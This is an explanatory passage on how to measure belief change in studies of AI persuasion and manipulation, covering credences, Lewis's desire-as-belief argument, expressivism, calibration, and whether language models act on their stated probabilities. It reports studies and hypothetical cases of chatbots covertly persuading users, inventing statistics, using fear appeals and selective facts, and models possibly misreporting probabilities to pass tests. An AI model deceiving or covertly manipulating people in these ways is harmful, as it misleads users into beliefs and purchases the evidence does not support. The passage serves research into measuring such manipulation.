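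Some other research fits less well. Cruz, Keating and colleagues (2026) tested whether messages work better if they target concepts that are central to an audience's shared way of thinking about a topic, and four studies failed to support the idea. Two methods of mapping the concepts, one based on attitudes and the other on meanings, also gave different maps. This doesn't contradict the focal-belief experiments, because Liu and colleagues asked each person individually, and what is central for an audience may be marginal for any given member. But it suggests that a persuader can't easily find a person's important beliefs without asking, which a chatbot is well placed to do.

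A Polish brain-imaging study also found that people with strong left-wing views became less confident in factual claims after reading counterarguments but barely changed their political beliefs (Dolan, 2026, *Challenges to political beliefs might engage brain networks tied to self-reflection*). The study treated these as two kinds of challenge, so it isn't evidence that people gave up the facts behind a political view and kept the view.

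The tone of an argument can matter as well as its target. In an earlier experiment, *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) used GPT-3 to write arguments against people's positions on their core issues. It found evidence that people's original attitudes became more extreme, but only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. Insults are hardly evidence for the view they attack, so people whose attitudes harden are probably reacting to the insults themselves. In the expectancy-value model, it isn't clear which belief (b) or evaluation (e) should change.

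Many experiments on AI persuasion measure attitudes without measuring the beliefs and values behind them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this group's attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, and 40% of the group had never had a conversation that mentioned the policy. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale.

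The researchers measured attitudes by asking people whether the government should provide a basic income, whether they supported a basic income of $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on. These questions are good for testing whether a chatbot can win votes for the policy. But they don't cover what people think the policy would do to prices or employment, so the half-point shift could have come from changed expectations, changed priorities or both.

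Velez and colleagues also compare their 0.034 standard deviations with an average fall of 0.45 in belief in conspiracy theories across nine trials with AI dialogues. The shared unit allows the comparison, but the outcomes are still different quantities. Belief in a conspiracy theory is about whether something happened, while the outcome Velez and colleagues measured is about what a government should do. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers differ, which has no fixed relationship to how much evidence it would take to change those answers.

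### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Researchers might try to avoid these problems by treating the attitude itself as a credence. On this view, a person who supports the carbon tax at 80 out of 100 has a credence of 0.8 in the proposition "this tax would be good". Bayes' rule would then apply directly to support, and researchers could calculate a reference update for it.

Philosophers call a version of this proposal *desire as belief*. It conflicts with the view, associated with David Hume, that beliefs and desires are different kinds of mental state. Bradley and List (2008), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, describe the Humean view in terms of degrees. A person's degree of belief in a proposition is the weight they give it in their picture of the world, and their degree of desire for it is how much they prefer it to be true. David Lewis defended this separation in two papers, in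 1988 and 1996, arguing that desire as belief contradicts standard decision theory.

Let A be the proposition that parliament adopts the carbon tax, and G the proposition that adopting it would be good. C is Maria's credence and V is how much she wants something, from 0 to 1. In a simple form, the argument has three premises:

1. *Desire as belief:* however a rational person's credences change, V(A) = C(G), and G is the same proposition throughout.
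2. *Conditionalisation:* when a rational person learns that something is true, their new credence in any proposition is their old credence in it given what they learned.
3. *Invariance:* learning that A is true doesn't change V(A).

The third premise is the least obvious. Lewis relied on *evidential decision theory*, in which the value of A is an average of how good things would be in the situations where A is true, weighted by how likely each one is given A. That average excludes situations where A is false, so it stays the same when Maria learns that A is true and rules those situations out.

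Suppose Maria learns that the tax has passed. By the second premise, her new credence in G is her old credence in G given A. By the first, this is also how much she now wants the tax. By the third, she wants it as much as she did before the news, which was C(G). Therefore C(G) = C(G given A), so learning that parliament adopted the tax can't change her credence that it is good.

That is already hard to accept. If Maria thinks her parliament usually rejects bad taxes, she should be more confident that this one is good when she hears that it has passed. But the proposal is in trouble even if she thinks parliament is no better than a coin toss. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.25 to each of four possibilities:

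| | Tax would be good | Tax would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament adopts it | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Parliament rejects it | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Here C(G) and C(G given A) are both 0.5, as required. Then a well-informed friend tells Maria only that parliament did not reject a bad tax. This rules out the bottom right possibility and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Her credence that the tax would be good is now 2/3, but her credence that it would be good given that parliament adopts it is still 1/2. The premises imply that these credences are equal for any rational person, yet Maria's differ because she followed the second premise.

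The result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. If C(A) = a, C(G) = g, and A and G are independent, the friend's news raises C(G) to g/(a + g − ag) but leaves C(G given A) at g. The two values are equal only if Maria was already certain of A, certain of G or certain that G is false, so desire as belief can hold only for people with little left to learn.

There are several ways to resist this argument, and they have different consequences for someone who wants to record support as a probability.

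The simplest way to avoid the contradiction is to replace the credence with an average. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that a rational person desires something to the extent of its *expected goodness*, and that this is consistent with decision theory. In the parliament example, where the tax is either good (1) or not (0), its expected goodness if adopted is C(G given A). This equals 1/2 both before and after the friend's news, so there is no contradiction. Broome thinks Humeans and their opponents should both accept this view, since it claims only that a rational person's desires match expected goodness, not that desires are beliefs.

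Once goodness comes in more than two degrees, this average is no longer a probability. Suppose Maria thinks the tax has a 90% chance of doing a little good (worth 1) and a 10% chance of making no difference (worth 0). Tom thinks it has a 30% chance of doing a lot of good (worth 3) and a 70% chance of making no difference. Both have an expected goodness of 0.9, but Maria's credence that the tax would do good is 0.9 and Tom's is 0.3.

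Bayes' rule still applies to the credences behind the average. Suppose Maria and Tom both see evidence that is three times as probable if their hopes for the tax are right as it would be if the tax made no difference. Maria's credence rises from 0.9 to 0.96, and so does her expected goodness. Tom's credence rises from 0.3 to 0.56, and his expected goodness rises to 1.69. They started with the same level of support and saw equally strong evidence, but Tom should now support the tax much more than Maria. A researcher who had recorded only their initial expected goodness of 0.9 couldn't have calculated either result.

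Another reply targets Invariance. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson show that it conflicts with the standard formulation of the decision theory Lewis assumed. In that formulation, a proposition's value is something like how welcome the news of it would be, and a proposition that is certain to be true has a value of zero. Once Maria knows that the tax has passed, hearing it again is no longer good news, so V(A) drops to zero even if she is still delighted with the tax. This is a serious objection to Lewis's argument, but it doesn't save the simple proposal. Bradley and Stefánsson also refute, without using Invariance, the versions of desire as belief that allow only two levels of goodness.

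A third response is to change the decision theory. In *causal* decision theory, the value of an act depends on what it would bring about, not on what it would be evidence for. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, examined how Lewis's argument fares under such alternatives. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, replies that versions of the argument still work under some formulations of causal decision theory. The argument can't be set up in the philosopher James Joyce's formulation, but Williams considers that formulation objectionable for other reasons.

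Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, find a different gap in Lewis's argument, which they call the indexicality loophole. An *indexical* word, such as "here" or "I", refers to different things depending on who uses it and when. Lewis's argument requires "the tax would be good" to express the same proposition before and after Maria learns something. But if "good" is partly indexical, and whether something is good depends on the state of mind of the person judging it, the sentence may express a different proposition after she learns it.

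This may well be a good defence of the philosophical thesis, but it would create a problem for an experiment. Bayes' rule describes how a credence in a single proposition should change. If Maria's "good" means something different after her talk with a chatbot, her answers before and after it are about different propositions, so the difference between them is not an update.

Lewis's argument is compatible with asking people how probable it is that a policy would be good. Researchers may learn a lot from the answers if they explain what "good" means, perhaps as "would leave most households better off within ten years". But the argument undermines the assumption that these answers measure how strongly people support the policy, or that a support rating can substitute for the probabilities they give.

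### Can people be 80% sure that something is wrong?

The idea of a credence in "this tax would be good" also assumes that the sentence expresses something people can believe. Some philosophers deny this. *Metaethical Implications*, by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, describes a simple form of *non-cognitivism*, according to which making a moral judgement expresses a desire instead of a belief. *Expressivism* is a family of non-cognitivist views. An expressivist would say that when Maria calls the tax unfair, she is expressing disapproval of it, not describing a property it has.

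People seem to hold moral views with varying degrees of certainty. Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson (2020), in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, point out that a person can be fairly confident that euthanasia is permissible, just as they can be that there is life on other planets. MacAskill and colleagues say that non-cognitivists generally agree that they have to explain these degrees of certainty rather than explain them away.

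Expressivists can easily explain some moral uncertainty. If Maria disapproves of taxes that fall mainly on the poor and is 60% sure that a proposed tax would, her doubt about whether it is unfair is an ordinary credence about who will pay. *Fundamental* moral uncertainty is harder to explain because it remains when the facts are settled. Maria might know exactly what every household will pay and still be unsure whether it is wrong to charge a poor family more for heating to protect people who haven't been born yet. Her uncertainty is no longer about the facts, so an expressivist has to explain it as a feature of her disapproval.

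Michael Smith argued in 2002 that a desire can't represent both of the ways in which moral judgements vary. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, explains that people can be more or less sure of a moral judgement, and the reasons it is about can be stronger or weaker. For example, Maria may be certain that exempting private jets from the tax would be slightly unfair. She may also have only a 25% credence that the heating charges are wrong, but think that if they are, they are four times as bad as the exemption. The strength of a desire could represent either her certainty or the seriousness of the wrong, but not both. If the strength of her disapproval were the product of the two, it would be the same in both cases (1 × 1 and 0.25 × 4), and the difference between them would be lost. Similarly, a single attitude score hides the difference between persuaders who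 change beliefs and persuaders who change evaluations.

Expressivists have tried to find a second dimension. In 2007, Ridge proposed that certainty is a matter of relative motivation, so that being surer that something is wrong means being more strongly motivated to avoid it. In *Expressivism and moral certitude* (2009), Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson objected, among other things, that certainty needs a scale from 0 to 1, and it is hard to say what a completely strong motivation would be, since it always seems possible to want something a little more. Ridge has since abandoned the account.

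Sepielli's solution uses an idea from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. On Schroeder's account, to think that stealing is wrong is to be *for* blaming people who steal, where "being for" is a basic positive attitude toward an action. The strength of this attitude can vary separately from the amount of blame it favors. Maria can be strongly for blaming people a little, which corresponds to being sure that something is slightly wrong. She can also be weakly for blaming people a lot, which corresponds to suspecting that something is terribly wrong.

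Sepielli adds that any form of non-cognitivism with a chance of solving certain older problems can use the same solution. One is the Frege–Geach problem, which is to explain how moral sentences can work in logical arguments. Others concern probabilistic consistency, which a researcher would need here. If Maria is 80% sure that the tax is unfair, she should be 20% sure that it isn't. An expressivist has to explain why being 80% sure of both would be a mistake, when having two strong desires that conflict isn't obviously one.

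Bykvist and Olson (2012) argue in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude* that Sepielli's account has many of the problems of earlier attempts and some of its own. Their objection to Ridge about the top of the scale seems relevant here too, because being *completely* for something is no clearer an idea than being completely motivated. John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder made two more proposals in 2016, and Bykvist and Olson (2017) rejected both. Bykvist and Olson have found problems with every solution they have examined, but they have not proved that expressivists can't succeed.

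A researcher can record how sure people are that a policy is right as a number from 0 to 1, and can reasonably expect the numbers to obey the rules of probability, if some expressivist account works or if expressivism is false and moral judgements are ordinary beliefs. If expressivism is true but no such account works, a person who says they are "80% sure" that a tax is fundamentally wrong isn't reporting a credence. They may be reporting how strongly they disapprove, and their percentages for that claim and its opposite need not add up to 100.

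Even in the first two cases, the researcher would also have to ask how much is at stake. A voter who is 95% sure that a carbon tax is right but thinks the benefits are tiny might rate it 60 out of 100. Another voter who is only 55% sure but thinks it could save many lives might rate it 90 and spend her weekends campaigning for it.

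## What makes a stated probability a degree of belief

When a survey participant types "55" into a box, the researcher would like to treat it as a credence of 0.55. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the participant meant and on what a credence is, which philosophers disagree about.

### Betting, choosing and believing

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined credence in terms of betting. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the trial of social media and attention finds the predicted difference, and nothing otherwise. On his definition, the schoolteacher's credence is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, so a price of 55p means a credence of 0.55.

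The betting account is the basis of an argument that credences should obey the rules of probability. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.51 in both a claim and its negation. They would pay 51 cents for a ticket on each that pays $1 if it is true, or $1.02 for the pair. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they are certain to lose 2 cents. If both credences were 0.49, they would sell the pair for 98 cents and then have to pay out $1. Only credences that add up to 1 avoid both losses, and a bookmaker can construct similar bets against anyone who breaks the other rules of probability.

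The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some versions of the argument assume people will accept any bet that matches their credences. Many people would not. The teacher may disapprove of gambling, or dislike risk so much that she would pay only 40p. If the ticket paid £10,000, someone who works for a social media company might pay a high price for it as insurance against losing his job. A weaker version claims only that incoherent credences would make a foolish set of bets look fair, which gives even someone who never bets a reason to avoid such credences.

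The British philosopher Frank Ramsey also began with betting, but he showed how to infer credences from preferences without assuming that people value money in any particular way. Suppose the teacher would rather have a holiday than a book, and doesn't care how a coin lands apart from any prize that depends on it.

1. Offer her "holiday if heads, book if tails" or the reverse. If she is indifferent, her credence in heads must be 0.5, because otherwise she would want the holiday on the likelier side.
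2. Use the coin to build a scale of value, with the book at 0 and the holiday at 1. Anything she likes exactly as much as a coin toss between the two is worth 0.5, and further tosses fill in the rest of the scale.
3. Find a prize she likes exactly as much as "holiday if the trial finds the difference, book if it doesn't". If that prize is worth 0.55, so is the gamble, and her credence in the trial claim is 0.55.

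Many later philosophers kept the general idea that a person's credences are the states that, together with their desires, best explain their choices. But different combinations of credences and desires can explain the same choice. A man who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely, or he may think it unlikely but want to protect an expensive suit. Ramsey's method separates credences from desires by using many choices, but it works only if the person's preferences are consistent.

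Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that all these accounts fail and that we should treat credence as a *primitive* concept, understood through its place in our best theory of rational belief and decision. A monk with no preferences would have no reason to choose one bet over another, but he could still think rain more likely than snow. On this view, a person's choices and statements are evidence of her credences but don't define them, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever.

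This last view suits survey research best because it lets a typed percentage count as evidence even if the person would never bet on it. But it means the percentage could differ from the person's credence, so a researcher should look for other evidence that supports it.

### Coherence, honesty, calibration and accuracy

A set of stated probabilities is *coherent* if the numbers obey the rules of probability, and *honest* if they match the person's credences. It is *calibrated* if the numbers match how often the claims are true, and *accurate* to the extent that it gives high probabilities to true claims and low ones to false claims.

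A person's stated probabilities can be coherent, honest or accurate without being all three. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) imagine a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster is coherent and may be honest, but will almost certainly be wrong. A man who is 90% sure that a safe vaccine is dangerous, but types 5% because he doesn't want to look like a crank, gives an accurate answer dishonestly.

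Calibration and accuracy are the easiest to confuse. Suppose three people judge ten claims made by a chatbot:

| Claim | Nadia | Owen | Priya | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 100% | True |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 100% | True |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 100% | True |
| 4 | 50% | 80% | 100% | True |
| 5 | 50% | 80% | 100% | False |
| 6 | 50% | 20% | 0% | True |
| 7 | 50% | 20% | 0% | False |
| 8 | 50% | 20% | 0% | False |
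| 9 | 50% | 20% | 0% | False |
| 10 | 50% | 20% | 0% | False |

Nadia is perfectly calibrated, because half of the claims she gave 50% are true, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which claims to trust. Owen is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts do help, because four of the five claims he gave 80% are true and only one of the five he gave 20% is. Priya is badly calibrated, because she was certain about two claims that she got wrong. She is still more accurate than Nadia on one common measure, the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome (with true as 1 and false as 0). That average is 0.25 for Nadia, 0.20 for Priya and 0.16 for Owen.

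Calibration is a property of a set of judgements, so a single judgement usually can't show whether someone is well calibrated. Owen's 80% for claim 5 looks bad by itself, but a well-calibrated person is wrong about one in five of the claims they give 80%. The exceptions are 0% and 100%, where a single mistake shows overconfidence. Even ten judgements are too few for most purposes, because a perfectly calibrated person who gives 70% to each of ten unrelated claims will see exactly seven come true only about a quarter of the time.

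Calibration is hard to check in persuasion experiments in which each participant judges one claim. If 1,000 people give 70% to the same claim, they will all be right or all be wrong, so researchers learn almost nothing about their calibration. With many different claims, researchers can check calibration across the group, but the individuals may still be badly calibrated. Among people who answer 70%, for example, half might be right 90% of the time when they give that answer, and the other half 50% of the time.

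Experts need the same check. In Issues in Science and Technology, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff contrasts experts whose confidence we should discount with experts who know how much they know. We can tell them apart only if they state their confidence explicitly and someone compares it with what happens.

### What people mean by a percentage

When a typed percentage differs from a person's credence, it is probably more often because they use the number to mean something else than because they are dishonest.

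The best-studied case of a stated probability that may not be a degree of belief is 50%. Surveys that asked for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, found suspiciously many answers of exactly 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the excess to open-ended questions, in which people supply their own number. The excess vanished when the researchers offered a scale with explicit response options. Some respondents seemed to use 50 as "fifty-fifty", to mean they had no idea. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, therefore looked for ways to redistribute the surplus 50s to other probabilities.

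Suppose a woman says her chance of dying from breast cancer is 50%, reads a leaflet, and then says it is 3%. If both answers are taken literally, her odds fell by a factor of about 32, which would require very strong evidence. But if she meant "no idea" by 50%, she had no such credence to revise, and the leaflet may have given her the first number she had seen on the subject. A researcher then couldn't use the two answers to judge whether the leaflet had moved her too far, because the first wasn't a probability.

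Economists who use survey probabilities to model people's decisions have the same difficulty. *What can we learn from the fifties?* describes clusters of 50% answers in several surveys and argues that some are probably uninformative. Others will be real estimates, so discarding them all would lose good data. To tell the two apart, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 respondents for their probabilities of living or dying in the next ten years, and also asked whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they didn't know the chances.

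Persuasion researchers could easily add that question. It would be particularly useful in the conspiracy experiments of Costello and colleagues, because the midpoint of their slider is labelled "uncertain" and people with no idea may well choose it.

Rounding causes larger errors at the ends of the scale than in the middle. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten might type 70 for any credence from 0.65 to 0.75, or odds from about 1.9 to 3. If she types 100 for a credence of 0.96, no evidence could lower her reported credence under Bayes' rule. People may also type 100 for anything they simply believe. According to the *Lockean thesis*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* discusses, a person should believe a proposition if and only if her credence in it is above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, a 100 that means "I believe it" could stand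 for any credence above 0.9.

Rounding can make coherent people look incoherent. A detective who thinks that exactly one of three suspects is guilty, and that each is equally likely to be, has a credence of 1/3 in each suspect's guilt. If he rounds this to 30% for each, his answers add up to 90% instead of 100%.

A deeper problem with vague statements is that there may be no single proposition for the percentage to be about. Take "AI tools can be beneficial". If "can" means that at least one AI tool has helped at least one person, the statement is obviously true, and anyone who has used a decent translation app should answer close to 100. Someone who answers 60 may mean that AI tools are moderately beneficial, or that about 60% of them are, but probably doesn't mean that there is a 40% chance that no such tool exists.

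More information wouldn't necessarily change this answer. A credence of 0.6 should move toward 0 or 1 as someone learns the relevant facts, but a person who knew everything about every AI tool might still answer 60. Similarly, you can know exactly how many hairs a man has on his head and still be inclined to put "he is bald" at 50.

### The weight of evidence

Even a sincere credence in a clear proposition doesn't show how much evidence the person has for it. The economist John Maynard Keynes called this the *weight* of the evidence. Two people with the same credence can have very different amounts of evidence, in which case they should react differently to the same argument.

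Suppose Jonas has never used a certain chatbot and considers every accuracy rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. His credence that its next factual claim will be true is 0.5. Ines started with the same view but has since checked 100 of the chatbot's claims and found 50 true, so her credence is also 0.5. Both now watch someone check five more claims, and all five are true.

For people who start like Jonas, the right credence after seeing s true claims out of n is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This formula gives the following credences:

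| | Before the five claims | After the five claims |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 1/2 = 0.50 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |
| Ines | 51/102 = 0.50 | 56/107 ≈ 0.52 |

This is consistent with Bayes' rule. The rule gives the same new credence to any two people with the same prior credence and likelihood ratio, but Jonas and Ines have different likelihood ratios. For Jonas, five true claims are six times as probable if the next claim is true as if it is false, because a true claim would suggest that the chatbot is reliable. Ines already has a good idea of how reliable it is, so her ratio is only about 1.1.

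The reference update therefore depends on what people already know as well as on their credence and the argument they hear. If a persuader uses the five claims to move both to 0.86, Jonas has changed his mind by exactly the right amount and Ines by far too much. A study that recorded only two credences per person would show the same change for both.

Weight also matters because people start with different evidence. A policy researcher who has already taken into account the study a chatbot cites should barely change her belief when she hears about it again, while someone who has never heard of it should change theirs a good deal. To measure this, researchers could ask people what they know about a topic or which arguments they have already heard. The second slider in PUPPET, on which people rate their confidence in their belief, may capture some of this, but people can also be confident for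 bad reasons.

### People without precise credences

Some people object that credences don't exist, at least not as precise numbers. The teacher said 0.55, but she would probably struggle to explain why it wasn't 0.57, and perhaps nothing about her thoughts or choices would settle which number was right.

One reply is to represent her by a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose every value from 0.40 to 0.70 is compatible with her state of mind. She would buy the £1 ticket for less than 40p or sell it for more than 70p, and between those prices she might do neither. Bayes' rule then applies to each value in the range. If she hears about the pilot study, with its likelihood ratio of 3, her range moves to about 0.67 to 0.88.

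The reference update also becomes a range, but it can still support a firm judgement. If a chatbot's account of the study leaves her between 0.90 and 0.97, it has moved her too far whichever starting value we choose. If she ends up between 0.70 and 0.90, it is less clear whether it has moved her too far, because a small part of that range isn't justified.

Ranges also seem a natural way to represent weight, since someone with little evidence can have a wide range. But if a person who knows nothing has a range covering every value between 0 and 1, applying Bayes' rule to each value produces the same range again, so she could never learn anything. Starting with a narrower range avoids this, but then someone can ask why it begins at 0.40 and not 0.41.

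A second reply starts from comparisons, which most people find easier than numbers. The teacher may be sure that the trial claim is more likely than heads on a fair coin and less likely than rolling anything but a six on a fair die. That puts her credence between 0.50 and 0.83 without her having to give a number. Further comparisons may narrow the range, and they can stop when she no longer has an opinion.

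So the objection is a good reason not to rely on the second decimal place of a stated probability. It is a much weaker reason to reject the idea of credence, because people who can't choose between 0.55 and 0.57 can usually rule out 0.05 and 0.95 without hesitation.

### Do language models act on the probabilities they state?

Studies of manipulation increasingly use language models in place of human listeners, as Moore and colleagues did with their simulated listener. Researchers can question a model thousands of times, starting afresh each time, so they can compare its stated probabilities with its choices much more thoroughly than they could with a person.

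In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with their choices in four medical tasks. They asked four model set-ups, including two versions of GPT-5, for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability captures everything the model has worked out about the patient, also knowing its choice shouldn't help predict the true diagnosis.

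The choices contained extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding the choice reduced prediction errors by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by only about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. In nine of the 16 combinations, the models' choices also clearly shifted in a consistent direction as their stated probabilities rose, and only one combination clearly violated this pattern. These tests can expose a mismatch between stated probabilities and choices, but Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated model could pass both while deliberately misreporting.

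Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took an approach that fits well with the idea that reports and choices both reflect credence imperfectly. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases, 500 in each of three areas: kidney disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They tested whether a single hidden number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the others. For the most capable models it predicted them well, and the stated probability alone provided over 90% of that predictive power.

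Weaker models were less consistent when questions described the same decision in different ways. For example, a bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above 1/3, so it is equivalent to an instruction to act above that threshold. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet, although risk aversion could explain this. The strongest models showed almost no difference.

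In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used made-up data with known correct probabilities, so they could separate errors in a model's stated probability from choices that didn't fit that probability. On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no consequential errors of either kind. With reasoning turned off, many of its choices didn't fit its stated probabilities. Even when the researchers gave it the probability, it chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time.

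In the same study, training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to state better probabilities didn't improve its choices to the same extent. Training it on choices improved them but barely changed its stated probabilities. A developer could therefore produce a simulated listener that states excellent probabilities but doesn't act on them.

Stated probabilities can also conflict with each other. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about stock returns and calculated how much a bettor could be sure to win from their answers. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other. A bettor could buy two tickets for a total of about 78 cents, one paying $1 on the fall and one paying $1 on the rise, then sell a ticket paying $1 on either outcome for about 82 cents and keep the difference whatever happened. The guaranteed profit averaged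 about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most coherent model and 20 cents for the least coherent. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold, which is a concern when measuring the effect of a long persuasive conversation.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes simpler checks that would be easy to add to a manipulation study, such as whether a model gives the same probability to two descriptions of one event, and whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1.

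These results support using a capable model's stated probability as a measure of something that also guides its choices, at least when the model can reason before answering. But in these tests the models gave their own forecasts and diagnoses. A simulated listener has to answer as someone else, such as a teacher who distrusts social media, and a model can answer consistently in that role without resembling any real teacher.

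A model's stated probability also depends on the reasoning it writes first, which can differ from run to run. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, differences in that reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the stated probabilities. A simulated listener might therefore move from 0.55 to 0.65 without any persuasion. To measure the persuader's effect, researchers need to run the same listener many times with and without the persuasive messages.

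## Which variable formal definitions of manipulation need

Most formal definitions of manipulation and deception compare a person's state after an interaction with a standard, such as the truth, the credence that the evidence justified, or the preferences the person would have had without the interaction. Other definitions concern only how the influence worked. The choice of definition largely determines which belief variable a researcher has to record.

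Suppose Leila wonders whether the water pipes in her old flat are made of lead. Her credence is 0.25. If they are, replacing them would be worth £5,000 to her, so the expected benefit is 0.25 × £5,000 = £1,250. New pipes cost £2,000, so she decides against them. Then she talks to a plumbing company's chatbot, whose job is to sell new pipes. The conversation could go in four ways:

1. *True test.* The chatbot sends her a genuine water test, and it comes back positive. Such tests are positive in 90% of flats with lead pipes and 10% of flats without. The likelihood ratio is 9, so her odds should rise from 1/3 to 3, and her credence rises to 0.75.
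2. *False statistic.* The chatbot tells her that a survey found lead pipes in 75% of the flats in her building. There was no survey, but she trusts the chatbot and her credence rises to 0.75.
3. *Fear appeal.* The chatbot describes at length what lead does to a child's brain. She knew the facts already and her credence stays at 0.25, but avoiding lead is now worth £10,000 to her.
4. *Selective facts.* The chatbot has many true facts about the building. Half point to lead pipes, and the other half point away from them equally strongly. It mentions only the first half, and her credence rises to 0.75.

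Leila buys the pipes in every case, because the expected benefit is now £3,750, or £2,500 after the fear appeal.

### Comparison with the truth

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, define deception in a way that applies to both people and AI systems, and they infer beliefs from actions. Let a(true) be what Leila would do if she observed that a proposition was true, a(false) what she would do if she observed that it was false, and a what she actually does. She believes the proposition if

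a(true) ≠ a(false) and a = a(true)

An AI deceives a person about a proposition if it intentionally causes her decision, she believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and the AI doesn't believe it.

A researcher can apply this definition without asking Leila anything, but it can attribute beliefs to her that she doesn't have, because her actions depend on the stakes as well as on her credence. After the fear appeal, she buys new pipes. She would also do this if she knew the old ones were lead, but not if she knew they were copper, so by this definition she believes they are lead, although her credence is only 0.25. If they are copper and the chatbot knows it, the fear appeal is deception about the pipes under this definition.

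Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, use credences directly. They simulated conversations between language models, such as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, and described the world as a list of features that are each true (1) or false (0). Their *belief misalignment* score is

(distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) / n

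where the distance is the sum, over all features, of the gap between the listener's credence and the truth, and n is the number of messages the speaker sent. Suppose a house has no garage and no garden, and the buyer starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. After four messages, the buyer's credence in a garage is 0.9. The distance has risen from 1.0 to 1.4, so the score is 0.4/4 = 0.1. A positive score means that the listener moved away from the truth.

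An earlier score, *deceptive regret*, adds up the sizes of the changes in credence whether or not they are toward the truth, so a seller who corrects a buyer's mistake can score as high as one who causes it. When 20 people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness, their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and 0.74 with deceptive regret. Measures based on the messages alone, such as the number of false ones, correlated at 0.58 to 0.67. This is some evidence that people care about what a listener ends up believing, though with 60 dialogues the gap between the top two scores could be chance. The credences also came from a simulated listener, not real buyers.

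Good evidence sometimes misleads, which is a problem for any measure that compares beliefs with the truth. If Leila's pipes are copper, the genuine test was a false alarm, and it gets the same misalignment score as the false statistic. If they are lead, the false statistic brought her closer to the truth, so its score is negative. Ward and colleagues' definition handles the false alarm better, because a chatbot that trusted the test would also believe that the pipes were lead. The misalignment score is a reasonable measure of how well informed someone is after a conversation, but it can't distinguish a lie from good evidence that happened to mislead.

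### Comparison with what the evidence warranted

The reference update solves this problem by replacing the truth with the credence that the evidence justified. In log-odds, the excess is

excess = log-odds after − (log-odds before + log of the likelihood ratio)

For the true test, the excess is 1.10 − (−1.10 + 2.20) = 0, whether or not the pipes are lead. The false statistic had no connection to the pipes, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and the excess is 2.20. For the schoolteacher who should have moved from 0.55 to 0.79 but ended at 0.95, the excess is about 1.65. The chatbot had the same effect on her as extra evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5.

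The hard part is finding the likelihood ratio. It is easiest when the evidence is a series of successes and failures, as in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which compares people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy with a Bayesian benchmark. In a more general form of the formula used for Jonas and Ines, someone who expects an accuracy of p, with the weight of S earlier observations, should move to

(S × p + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

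With S = 10, a person who expects the AI to be right 60% of the time and sees four correct answers and one wrong one should move to 10/15, or 67%. No such formula exists for ten minutes of argument about immigration. Researchers would have to judge how much more likely each argument would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and reasonable people could disagree about those judgments.

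Akbulut and colleagues avoid this calculation by using their cards as the baseline, but we can't determine from the cards how far people ought to have moved.

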